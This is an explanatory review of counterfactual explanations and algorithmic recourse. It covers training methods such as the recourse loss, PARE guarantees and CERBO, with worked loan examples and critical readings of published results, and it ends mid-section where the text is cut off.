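# Training models to produce actionable and plausible explanations

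## Counterfactual explanations and why a model's training affects them

A bank decides on loans using a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, whose only two features are age and debt. The classifier rejects an applicant who is 25 and owes €20,000. A counterfactual explanation of that decision is a changed version of her input for which the classifier would give the output she wants, such as the same applicant with a debt of €15,000. The explanation tells her something about the decision without describing the inside of the model, which may have millions of parameters. It can also serve as advice. If she could make the change herself and it would get the loan approved, she has what the literature calls recourse.

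Which changes to an input will change a classifier's prediction depends on what the classifier has learned. Most research on counterfactual explanations takes the trained model as given and improves the search for them. A smaller body of work changes the training so that there are realistic and feasible counterfactuals to find.

### Properties of a counterfactual

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, illustrate the problem with debt and age too; the figures that follow are invented. Suppose the classifier computes

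$$\text{score} = \text{age} - 2 \times \text{debt in thousands of euros} + 5$$

and approves the loan when the score is zero or more. The applicant's score is 25 − 40 + 5 = −10. Repaying €5,000 would bring it to zero, and so would being ten years older. Suppose also that most borrowers of her age who repaid their loans had debts below €8,000.

| Property | Meaning | A counterfactual that has it | A counterfactual that lacks it |
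|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | It obtains the desired output from the model | Debt €15,000, age 25 (score 0) | Debt €18,000, age 25 (score −6) |
| Low in cost | It lies a short distance from the original input, as a stand-in for little effort | Debt €15,000, age 25 | Debt €6,000, age 25 |
| Actionable | It requires only changes the person can make, in a feasible direction and amount | Debt €15,000, age 25, if she can find €5,000 | Debt €20,000, age 35 |
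| Plausible | It resembles real examples of the target class | Debt €6,000, age 25 | Debt €15,000, age 25 |

Age is an immutable feature here, an input the person cannot change. She will turn 35 in ten years, but waiting that long is not a practical way to get a loan.

The remaining property, faithfulness, means that a counterfactual reflects what the model has learned. A second classifier might have learned to link repayment almost wholly with age, so that it treats people over sixty as typical repayers whatever they owe. A counterfactual with an age of 62 and a debt of €20,000 would be faithful to this classifier, though useless to the applicant. A counterfactual with an age of 25 and a debt of €1,000 might also narrowly cross the threshold. It would be valid, plausible and perhaps actionable, but it would mislead her about what the classifier has learned.

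*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the difference between plausible and faithful counterfactuals. A counterfactual $x'$ for the desired class $y^+$ is plausible if it is a draw from $p(x \mid y^+)$, the true distribution of inputs in that class. It is faithful if it is a draw from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution that the model with parameters $\theta$ has in effect learned. Neither distribution can be observed directly, so the paper approximates both with samples. It measures plausibility by the counterfactual's average distance from real training examples of the desired class, and faithfulness by its average distance from artificial inputs drawn from the model. A sampler generates these artificial inputs by starting from random values and moving in noisy steps towards low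 energy. Energy is a score computed from the model's outputs that is low for inputs the model treats as typical of a class.

These properties trade off against each other. A counterfactual that changes the input only slightly lies just across the decision boundary, where there are few clear members of the desired class. Altmeyer and colleagues found that counterfactuals closer to the original input tended to be less plausible and less faithful.

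### Searching for a counterfactual

The usual search goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their opening example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan at £45,000. In the form that later papers use, the search problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{loss}\big(f(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, d(x, x')$$

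where $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input and $d$ a distance. The first term is small when the model assigns $x'$ to the desired class, and the second is small when $x'$ stays near $x$. The weight $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$ sets how much distance counts. (The 2017 paper put the weight on the prediction term and raised it in steps, which strikes the same balance from the other side.)

The search for a counterfactual keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input by gradient descent, whereas ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the loss is low. An optimiser computes how a small change in each feature would affect the objective, shifts the features slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Because this search can settle in a poor local solution, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

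The counterfactuals a search returns depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, which treats one grade point like one exam point, the search returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. They got sensible values by dividing each feature's absolute change by its typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This distance also favours changes to few features, and in all five cases the grade-point average did not change. For both black students in the group, however, the counterfactual changed race to white as well as changing the exam score. This is good evidence that the network's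 predictions depended on race, but it is worthless as advice because the search does not distinguish features a person can change from those she cannot.

### Linear models without recourse

One repair is to forbid the search from touching immutable features. It helps only if some permitted change works, and Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, showed that even very simple models can fail this condition. They look for an action $a$ that solves

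$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \;\; a \in A(x)$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of changes feasible for a person with features $x$. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, an integer-programming solver either finds the cheapest such action or proves that none exists.

If the bank raised its required score to 35, some applicants would have no actionable counterfactual. Debt cannot fall below zero, so a 25-year-old could score at most 30. Nobody under thirty could get a loan, however little they owed, and no search method could find them a way to get one.

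Ustun and colleagues show that a linear classifier offers recourse to everyone if it uses only actionable features and does not put everybody in one class. It also offers recourse to everyone if its features have no upper or lower limits and at least one is actionable, though the required change might be absurd, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. Most real features have limits, and then a single immutable feature can be enough to deny some people recourse. This can happen even with the most accurate classifier possible. In one of the paper's constructions, that classifier approves only people who have a "yes" on every yes-or-no feature in a list, so anyone with a "no" on an immutable feature can never be approved.

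Ustun and colleagues showed that ordinary training choices can affect recourse. They fitted a series of logistic regressions to records of 30,000 credit-card customers, varying only the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero and so removes features. Test error hardly changed, but everyone had recourse at weak penalties and some people lost it at stronger ones. Among those who kept it, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles of the population, up from 20. Ustun and colleagues traced the missing recourse to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. A developer could replace it with a feature for recent defaults, which can change over time.

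A second experiment, on a different credit dataset, changed only the training examples. One model was trained on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same set without those under 35, and the researchers set both to approve a tenth of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. Neither experiment trained a model to improve recourse, but if models of nearly equal accuracy differ this much unintentionally, a developer can deliberately choose one with better recourse. The proofs that no recourse exists hold only for linear classifiers; for a neural network, a search may fail even when recourse exists.

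### The case for changing the model

Plausibility raises a different difficulty: a search method can always do something to improve it, but doing so may hide a fault in the model. Altmeyer and colleagues showed this with a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They used three search methods to alter an image of a nine so that the network would classify it as a seven. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A second method, which looks for inputs that the model classifies with very high confidence, returned something like an adversarial example, an input altered very slightly so that the model's answer changes although the right answer does not. The third, called REVISE, returned a fairly convincing seven. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven.

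REVISE's images are realistic because it searches only among those that a second model, a generative network trained separately on the same kind of data, can produce. The classifier labels the doctored nine a seven just as readily as it does the realistic seven. Someone who sees only the output of REVISE would wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned what a seven looks like.

The paper's measurements on tabular data support the same conclusion. For a group of ordinary neural networks trained on Californian housing data, REVISE roughly halved the average distance to real examples compared with the Wachter search, from 1.13 to 0.58. The distance to samples from the model itself hardly changed, at 3.96 for REVISE and 4.04 for Wachter. The paper's own method, ECCCo, steers the search towards inputs with low energy. Its counterfactuals were the closest to the model's samples, and so the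 most faithful, at 3.69, but they were also the farthest from real examples, at 1.94. This is what one would expect if the model had learned an unrealistic picture of the data, although the differences in faithfulness are modest and both measures depend on the choice of distance.

If the applicant follows REVISE's advice and brings her debt down to €6,000, she gets her loan, since the counterfactual is valid. The problem mostly affects those who have to judge the model, such as the bank that relies on it and the regulator who inspects it, and other applicants whom it might approve or reject for odd reasons. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, warns that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems, and one of the propositions attached to the dissertation calls plausibility "at all costs" a misguided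 aim for the field. *Counterfactual Training* concludes that developers should hold the model, rather than the explanation method, accountable for plausible and actionable explanations.

The argument from recourse seems to me-

rit more weight still, because no search can supply a change that the model does not allow. Blocking the search from altering age also leaves the classifier exactly as sensitive to age as before, and the applicant has to make up the whole shortfall through her debt. There is something to be said on the other side. A lender who only wants usable advice for its applicants, and whose model already offers everyone recourse, may do well enough with a good search method. Retraining requires control over the model, takes more computation, and may cost accuracy.

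### The training loss and its explanation term

Methods that change the model mostly share one form. They add to the ordinary prediction loss an explanation term, a part of the loss that depends on an explanation of the model and not only on its predictions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(f_\theta, x, y\big)$$

The penalty weight λ sets the weight of the explanation term relative to the prediction loss. It is separate from $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$, which is used in the search for a single counterfactual. Setting λ = 0 gives the baseline model, the same model trained without the explanation term. As λ grows, training produces better explanations but a worse predictive fit wherever the two conflict.

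The term can refer to different things:

- whether a recourse exists: the loss is high when a rejected person has no feasible change that would lead to approval;
- how realistic counterfactuals are: the loss is high when they differ from real examples of the desired class;
- which features an attribution names: the loss is high when a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction, puts weight on the wrong features.

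In each round of training, the algorithm computes the explanation, or a substitute for it, from the model's current weights, scores it, and adjusts the weights to lower the combined loss. For counterfactuals, this can mean running the search over inputs within each round. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, note that researchers usually choose differentiable explanations, because the optimiser has to compute how a small change in the weights would alter the explanation. Their loss is for cases where a person supplies the correct explanation, such as an outline of the object in a photograph, and the explanation term measures how much the model's explanation differs from it. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives a version with a third term, which regularises the explanation to limit overfitting and keep it interpretable.

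### Two meanings of "plausible"

Research on attributions and written explanations uses the word "plausible" in another sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), two common ways to measure plausibility are comparing the words a model highlights with those human annotators marked, and asking people directly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) finds that plausibility is measured in much the same way when language models write explanations of their own answers, and objects that comparison with a single human explanation penalises other valid ones.

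"Agreement with human reasons" is a clearer name for this property, and it lets "plausible" mean resemblance to real examples of the target class. An explanation can have one property without the other. A rejected loan applicant may find it convincing that she should halve her debt, even though hardly any real repayer has a record like the one she would then have. A typical repayer's record may also seem to her an odd answer to why the bank rejected her.

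Neither property guarantees faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, produces the reasons for a model's decisions. The text may read well because the generator has learned how people explain things, much as the REVISE seven looks right because a generative network has learned how people write digits. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge would take the explanation for the model's reasoning and the defendant would bear the legal consequences.

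## Training a model so that rejected people have a change available

Recourse is an obvious thing to train for, because searching a trained model can't add recourse that the model lacks. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2021) say in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* that they were the first to do this. Their method adds a recourse term to the training loss, then sets the approval threshold using held-out data so that the bank can promise recourse to a stated share of people.

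### The recourse loss

The method adapts adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels to make a model resist them. Suppose the model gives each input a score $g_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1 and approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold $t$. Adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(g_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

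where $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $\Delta$ a set of small alterations and λ the penalty weight. For each example the optimiser finds the alteration that damages the prediction most, then adjusts the weights to get the answer right anyway. Ross and colleagues instead minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(g_\theta(x+\delta), 1\big)\Big]$$

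The recourse loss replaces the maximum in adversarial training with a minimum, so the optimiser looks for the alteration that helps the applicant most. The label in the explanation term is always 1, for approval, so the term measures how close that alteration brings her to approval, whether or not she repaid. Unlike adversarial training, which makes a model's predictions hard to change, the recourse loss makes them easy to change, but only in permitted directions and only from rejection towards approval.

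The prediction loss and the recourse term both favour a high score for an applicant who repaid. They conflict for an applicant who defaulted, because the prediction loss lowers her current score while the recourse term raises the score she would have after the change. The model can reduce both by making the score depend more strongly on the features she can change. It can also reduce the recourse term by raising everyone's score, and only the prediction loss discourages this.

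The set $\Delta$ has the same role as $A(x)$ in the work of Ustun and colleagues. It must include the option of no change, and linear inequalities must describe its limits. Otherwise, the developer decides which changes to allow. A standard choice is to rescale the features to a common spread and let each one change by at most $\delta_{\max}$. Setting $\delta_i = 0$ for age rules out advice to be older, and $\delta_i \geq 0$ for income rules out advice to earn less. The set could also differ from person to person, so that people who cannot afford more education are not advised to get it.

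The inner minimum is itself a search for a counterfactual, and a full search for every example in every round would be slow. Ross and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near $x$ by a straight slope:

$$\ell\big(g_\theta(x+\delta), 1\big) \approx \ell\big(g_\theta(x), 1\big) + \nabla_x \ell\big(g_\theta(x), 1\big)^{\top} \delta$$

The first part does not depend on $\delta$, so only the slope matters. Minimising a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. If $\Delta$ simply gives each feature a range, the solution pushes every changeable feature to its limit in the direction that lowers the loss. Calling that solution $\delta^*$, the optimiser updates the weights with step size $\eta$:

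$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \Big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big(g_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \nabla_\theta \ell\big(g_\theta(x+\delta^*), 1\big)\Big]$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before $\eta$, but gradient descent needs a minus.)

### One update with numbers

In this example, which again uses invented figures, the training data record the applicant who is 25 and owes €20,000 as having defaulted. The average applicant is 40 and owes €18,000, with standard deviations of 15 years and €8,000, so her rescaled age is −1 and her rescaled debt is 0.25. The model is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its total into a score between 0 and 1. It starts with a weight of 1 on age, a weight of −1 on debt and an intercept of 0. Her total is −1.25, which gives a score of 0.22. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the model rejects her.

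She can reduce her debt by up to 0.75 standard deviations, or €6,000, but cannot change her age. Less debt brings her closer to approval, so the linear program returns the full reduction. Her rescaled debt is then −0.5 and her score is 0.38. She would still be rejected, so she has no recourse yet.

With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for each weight is the score minus the label, times the input, where the intercept counts as having an input of 1. In the order age, debt, intercept:

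- the prediction loss gives 0.22 × (−1, 0.25, 1) = (−0.22, 0.06, 0.22);
- the recourse term gives (0.38 − 1) × (−1, −0.5, 1) = (0.62, 0.31, −0.62), which λ = 0.8 scales to (0.50, 0.25, −0.50);
- the sum is (0.28, 0.30, −0.28).

The optimiser subtracts this sum from the weights. The table uses a step size of 1, far larger than in practice, to make the effect visible.

| | Weight on age | Weight on debt | Intercept | Her score now | Her score after repaying €6,000 |
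|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| After an update with λ = 0 | 1.22 | −1.06 | −0.22 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| After an update with λ = 0.8 | 0.72 | −1.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The ordinary update lowers both of her scores. With the recourse term, she is still rejected, but repaying €6,000 would now get her the loan. The model gives more weight to debt and less to age. Part of the effect comes from greater leniency, because the intercept has also risen and an applicant of average age and debt now scores 0.57 instead of 0.50.

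### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Training of this kind makes recourse more common but does not show how common it is. To measure this, Ross and colleagues take a sample of people the model did not see in training, compute a recommended change for each, apply it and record the new score. A low enough threshold would let nearly all of these people be approved. They look for the highest threshold at which a share of at least 1 − ε of the whole population can still be approved after a change.

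A sample may be luckier than the population, so the calculation leaves a margin. With 500 held-out people and ε = 0.05, one might expect to let 25 of them fall short. The binomial distribution permits only 16 if the bank wants 95 per cent confidence. In general the method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of sample, that

$$\Pr\big[g_\theta(x + \mathcal{A}(x)) \geq t\big] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

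where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the recommended change for a person with features $x$. Ross and colleagues call this condition "probably approximately has recourse", or PARE. Among the thresholds low enough to meet it, they pick the one with the best predictive performance.

The guarantee covers everyone, including people the model already approves, because making no change counts as a permitted change. A threshold of zero therefore satisfies the guarantee by approving all applicants. A bank could also approve 95 per cent of applicants, leave the rest with no way to change the decision, and still meet a 95 per cent guarantee.

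The guarantee also assumes that future applicants resemble the held-out sample and that the model stays the same. An applicant who spends a year paying off debt may then face a retrained model. The guarantee also covers only the model's decision. Ross and colleagues describe a person who raises her income, gets the loan and still fails to repay it.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments used four public datasets. Adult contains about 32,500 US census records from 1994, and an income above $50,000 served as a proxy for the ability to repay a loan. Compas covers about 6,000 criminal defendants labelled as high or low risk, Bail about 8,000 people labelled by their risk of reoffending, and German about 1,000 credit applicants. The model was a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Ross and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 2 and chose λ = 0.8 as the best compromise.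 For the main comparison, they set each model's threshold to maximise F1 rather than to meet the guarantee. F1 combines precision, the share of approvals that are correct, with recall, the share of deserving people whom the model approves.

Each recommended change could move a feature by at most 0.75 standard deviations. The changeable features were education and weekly working hours on Adult, education and prison rule violations on Bail, the number of prior crimes on Compas, and age and the credit given by the bank on German. Some of these features are hard to call actionable. In one example from the paper, a defendant is advised to reduce his prior crimes from 2 to 0.667. Ross and colleagues argue that people can wait and reapply, but waiting does not reduce the number of prior crimes unless old ones stop being counted.

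The table gives averages over three random splits of the data, with the baseline model's result before each arrow and the trained model's result after it. The last column shows the share of rejected people for whom a gradient search like that of Wachter and colleagues found recourse.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recourse among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.830 → 0.787 | 0.621 → 0.555 | 0.799 → 0.752 | 0.697 → 0.636 | 0.210 → 0.496 |
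| Compas | 0.667 → 0.565 | 0.655 → 0.561 | 0.850 → 0.991 | 0.739 → 0.717 | 0.579 → 1.000 |
| Bail | 0.643 → 0.629 | 0.646 → 0.644 | 0.968 → 0.930 | 0.775 → 0.760 | 0.317 → 1.000 |
| German | 0.600 → 0.527 | 0.364 → 0.317 | 0.583 → 0.638 | 0.447 → 0.419 | 0.804 → 0.864 |

Recourse rose on every dataset, but the measured change depended on the search used to find it. The one-step linear program used in training found recourse for few or no rejected people under the baseline models (a proportion of 0.007 on Adult, 0 on Compas and Bail, and 0.127 on German), and for 0.498 to 0.993 of them after training. This comparison favors the method, because the training tunes the model to that very search. Another search fitted a linear model around each person and passed it to the solver of Ustun and colleagues. On all four datasets, it found recourse less often after training; on Adult, the proportion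 fell from 0.220 to 0.053. Ross and colleagues suspect that their training makes the network less linear, so the linear model fits it less well. A bank that trained for recourse and then used the wrong search could tell many people that they have no options when they do.

### Whether accuracy suffers

In the table, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on Bail, 4.3 on Adult, 7.3 on German and 10.2 on Compas. These results do not support the published paper's abstract, which states that the guarantee comes "without sacrificing accuracy". F1 fell less, by between 0.015 and 0.061, so the claim is easier to defend on that measure. But F1 is lenient here, because a model that approves everyone can score well on it when most people belong in the positive class.

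Compas comes close to that case. Its precision, recall and accuracy together imply that the baseline classified about 72 per cent of defendants as low-risk and the trained model about 98 per cent. Classifying everyone as low-risk would have given an accuracy of about 0.56, and the trained model reached 0.565. The perfect recourse rate therefore covers only about 10 of the 500 people in each test set. On Bail, both models approved more than nine people in ten, so the rise in the recourse rate from 0.317 to 1.000 also concerns a small group. Adult gives better evidence, because the share approved rose only from about 32 to 34 per cent while the recourse rate among the rejected majority more than doubled.

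The experiment with guaranteed thresholds helps separate the effect of the training from that of leniency, because Ross and colleagues applied the PARE threshold, with ε and α both at 0.05, to the baseline model as well as the trained one. In the next table, "recourse" includes people approved outright, and the column for approving everyone is calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy above.

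| Dataset | F1 if everyone is approved (approximate) | Baseline with PARE threshold: F1 | Recourse | Trained model with PARE threshold: F1 | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.981 | 0.526 | 0.974 |
| Compas | 0.71 | 0.722 | 0.972 | 0.721 | 0.999 |
| Bail | 0.78 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.776 | 0.999 |
| German | 0.44 | 0.442 | 0.997 | 0.457 | 1.000 |

On Compas, Bail and German, moving the baseline's threshold was enough to give recourse to at least 97 per cent of people, at nearly the same F1 as the trained model's. Both models score about as well as one that approves everybody, and they probably approve nearly everybody themselves. The training clearly helps only on Adult. There, the baseline has to approve nearly everyone to meet the guarantee, and its F1 drops from 0.697 to 0.400, whereas the trained model's is 0.526. Relaxing ε and α to 0.25 raises the trained model's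 F1 to 0.613.

Ross and colleagues also varied the threshold on one split of the data. Recourse began to disappear at a lower threshold under the baseline than under the trained model. This supports the training term, but they used the one-step search, which misses most of the recourse available under the baseline. The two models may also approve different shares of people at the same threshold. A cleaner test would have both models reject the same share of people, then use the gradient search to count how many of those rejected have recourse.

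### Causal, realistic and robust changes

A model's decisions may be easy to change for bad reasons. Ross and colleagues checked for this in several ways. On the German dataset, they used a causal model from earlier research, in which changing one feature also changes the features that depend on it. The share of rejected people with recourse under these constraints rose as λ increased. This result is useful, but it comes from one dataset and depends on the accuracy of the causal model.

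To test realism, they trained classifiers to distinguish the altered inputs from original data. The classifiers were right 47 to 56 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The test is weak because an input with one or two features moved by less than a standard deviation is hard to spot under any model, and the paper gives no figure for the baseline. The test also compares the altered inputs with the data as a whole rather than with the target class, so it does not measure plausibility.

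They also added random noise to the recommended changes and checked whether the model still approved the person. On Compas and Bail it always did. On Adult, 86.5 per cent of the changes found by gradient search still led to approval, compared with all of them under the baseline, so some of the new recourse depends on following the advice fairly exactly. Training did not widen the gaps in recourse between white and non-white people on the three datasets tested, and on Adult it narrowed or even reversed the gap.

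The risk is clearest in an experiment with film reviews. Ross and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, to classify reviews as positive or negative, and defined a permitted change as replacing one noun or adjective with its antonym. With λ = 0.25, the share of negative reviews that such a swap could get classified as positive rose from 0.239 to 0.950, while accuracy fell from 0.875 to 0.862. But one of the swaps turns "There's no emotional pulse to Solaris" into "There's no unexcited pulse to Solaris", which does not read as praise. If the model's answer changes on a sentence like that, the result is closer to an adversarial example than to recourse. The loss does not distinguish the two, because it assigns the positive label to the altered input whatever the right answer is. The same fault would be harder to see in loan data, because nobody knows whether the applicant with altered features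 would have repaid.

### Later tests and extensions

Other researchers have since used the recourse loss. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) trained logistic regressions and neural networks with it on five datasets. Of the four penalty weights they tried, 0.8 again worked best throughout. They found the loss very effective at providing recourse that requires only small changes.

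Their main concern was recourse that still works when the person's own features differ slightly, for example because she is a year older when she reapplies. They prove that, under common assumptions, the smallest change that gets someone accepted never has this property, because if it still worked after a small shift against her, a slightly smaller change would have been enough originally. In their experiments, shifts of a hundredth of a standard deviation or less could undo the recourse if they were in the worst direction, which is a much harsher test than random noise. A different training term, which makes the model smoother and less reliant on features people cannot change, generally did better than the recourse loss at making recourse withstand these shifts.

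The original method needs gradients, which decision trees don't have. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the penalty as the tree grows. The algorithm chooses each split to minimise the error plus λ times the share of people who cannot reach an approving leaf within a set limit on effort. It then relabels some rejecting leaves as approving, so that enough people have recourse with the least loss of accuracy. With a correction for sample size, this relabelling gives a guarantee equivalent to PARE.

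On four datasets, their random forests offered recourse to more people than ordinary forests did, at comparable accuracy. The changes required were also smaller. On FICO, a credit dataset, the largest shift in any feature averaged 28 percentiles instead of 45. Their recourse rate again includes people approved outright, which can make it misleading. A forest trained only on actionable features reached 100 per cent recourse on another credit dataset by approving every applicant. Kanamori and colleagues warn that giving people who cannot repay an easy route to a loan might cause a financial crisis.

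*Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi, 2025) introduced RABIT, which applies the idea to gradient-boosted trees. These models add up the outputs of many small trees and are among the most popular for tabular data. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) reproduced RABIT's published accuracy and recourse rates on four datasets. It then tackled the problem that developers using any method with a penalty weight cannot directly specify how much recourse they want.

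Suppose training can produce only three models. The first has an error of 0.20 and gives nobody recourse, the second has an error of 0.27 and gives half of applicants recourse, and the third has an error of 0.30 and gives everyone recourse. A bank that wants recourse for at least half of its applicants should take the second. But if training minimises the error plus a weight λ times the share without recourse, the second model never has the lowest total. The first has the lowest total when λ is below 0.10, and the third does when λ is above 0.10. Hossain and colleagues prove the general form of this result. Their method, CERBO, avoids the problem by adjusting the weight after every tree until recourse reaches the requested rate.

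The CERBO preprint mostly measures recourse among rejected people only, so a model can't improve its score by approving everyone. On FICO, with changes limited to ten percentiles in total across all features, an ordinary boosted-tree model had an accuracy of 0.728, and a search found recourse for 9 per cent of the people the model rejected. With CERBO the figures were 0.719 and 91 per cent. The preprint also tests whether moving the threshold would work as well, applying eleven shifts to every ordinary and RABIT model. CERBO without any shift still offered the better trade-off between accuracy and recourse in 11 of 12 settings. The results of Ross and colleagues lacked this comparison, so the CERBO results are much stronger evidence that training can add recourse beyond what leniency provides, though they come from the method's own developers and are reported in a preprint.

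CERBO also replaces PARE with a guarantee about rejected people. In simulated deployments, it could guarantee recourse for 70 per cent of them in 11 of 12 settings, while RABIT could do so in 2. Where both methods could give a guarantee, the median loss of accuracy was 0.17 percentage points for CERBO and 0.66 for RABIT.

All these figures depend on which changes the developer considers easy enough for people to make. When Hossain and colleagues used RABIT's original cost measure on Adult, CERBO's recourse rate was 99.9 per cent. They did not count this result because the measure assigned almost no cost to a rise in capital gains from 0 to 1.

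## How robust and generative training make counterfactuals more realistic

The recourse loss makes decisions easier to change but does not keep the changed input realistic, which is why the classifier treated a review with an "unexcited pulse" as positive. This problem occurs even without a recourse loss. Ordinary training fits a classifier to the inputs in its data and constrains its output very little elsewhere, and a search for the nearest counterfactual often ends at an input unlike those in the data. Adversarial training can reduce this problem, as can generative training, which fits the model to the distribution of the inputs as well as their labels, so that its outputs indicate which inputs are typical of a class.

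### When a counterfactual is an adversarial example

Counterfactuals and adversarial examples come from nearly the same search, because both are small changes that alter a prediction. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how similar the results are when the model's score is linear near the input, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. If the search of Wachter and colleagues uses squared distance and aims for a score of $s$, it returns the change

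$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda_{\text{dist}} + \lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

DeepFool, a standard method for making adversarial examples, takes the shortest step to the decision boundary, where the score is zero:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $s = 0$, both changes point in the same direction, and they become identical as $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$ approaches zero. (The paper gives a different value of $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$ for the match, but that value does not fit its own formula.)

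The invented loan classifier, which computes age − 2 × debt + 5, gives the 25-year-old who owes €20,000 a score of −10. Its weights are 1 and −2, so $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5$, and DeepFool's change is 10/5 × (1, −2). This makes her two years older, lowers her debt by €4,000 and brings her score to zero. With $\lambda_{\text{dist}} = 5$, the counterfactual search goes half as far and leaves her score at −5. With a smaller weight on distance, it reaches the same point as DeepFool.

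The similarity also holds on real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult and Compas and compared which features each method changed most. The rank correlation between the counterfactual search and two attacks, including DeepFool, was between 0.92 and 0.97. For a counterfactual method and an attack that both use a generative model to stay near real data, the correlations were 0.98 and 1.00. The experiments allowed every feature to change, including age, so a bank that restricts its search would see less overlap.

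Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of the features. A change in debt can explain a decision to someone, whereas a list of altered pixel values cannot. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that researchers have made adversarial examples from tabular data and meaningful counterfactuals from images. He proposes two formal differences:

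- A counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different output, whether or not that output is correct.
- An adversarial example can be any input within a chosen distance that gets a different output, but the output must be wrong.

A classifier that was always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she has. The false entry changes the prediction, although her circumstances are the same.

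Freiesleben's distinction is more useful here because it shows what training could improve. If a model makes fewer errors near its data, there are fewer adversarial examples for the search to find. But the distinction is harder to apply to loans than to photographs, because it requires a correct label for the altered input, which loan data do not provide.

Freiesleben also explains why the nearest counterfactual for an image is usually adversarial. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and real images of different classes lie far apart. An input that is close to the original but gets a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output is unreliable on such inputs. Tabular data have fewer features and simpler relations between them, and counterfactual searches on such data tend to change only a few features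 at a time. The problem should therefore be milder for loan decisions, and correcting it should help less.

### Removing the short routes

Adversarial training makes it harder to cross the decision boundary with a meaningless change. In a linear model, the distance from an input to the boundary is $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert$, and the worst alteration of length $\epsilon$ moves the score by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$. Training against such alterations penalises large weights on features that do little to separate the classes, such as the number of pets. Once those weights shrink, a counterfactual search has to change features that matter more.

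Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, studied counterfactuals for image classifiers. They define a "visual counterfactual" as the image within a fixed distance of the original that the model assigns to the target class with the highest confidence. For an ordinary network, confidence rose sharply at once, though the image gained only fine-grained noise. Networks trained to resist alterations changed their prediction when visible features of the target class appeared, as earlier studies had also found.

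Adversarial training alone still leaves a network overconfident about images that belong to none of its classes. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second term, in a method they call RATIO:

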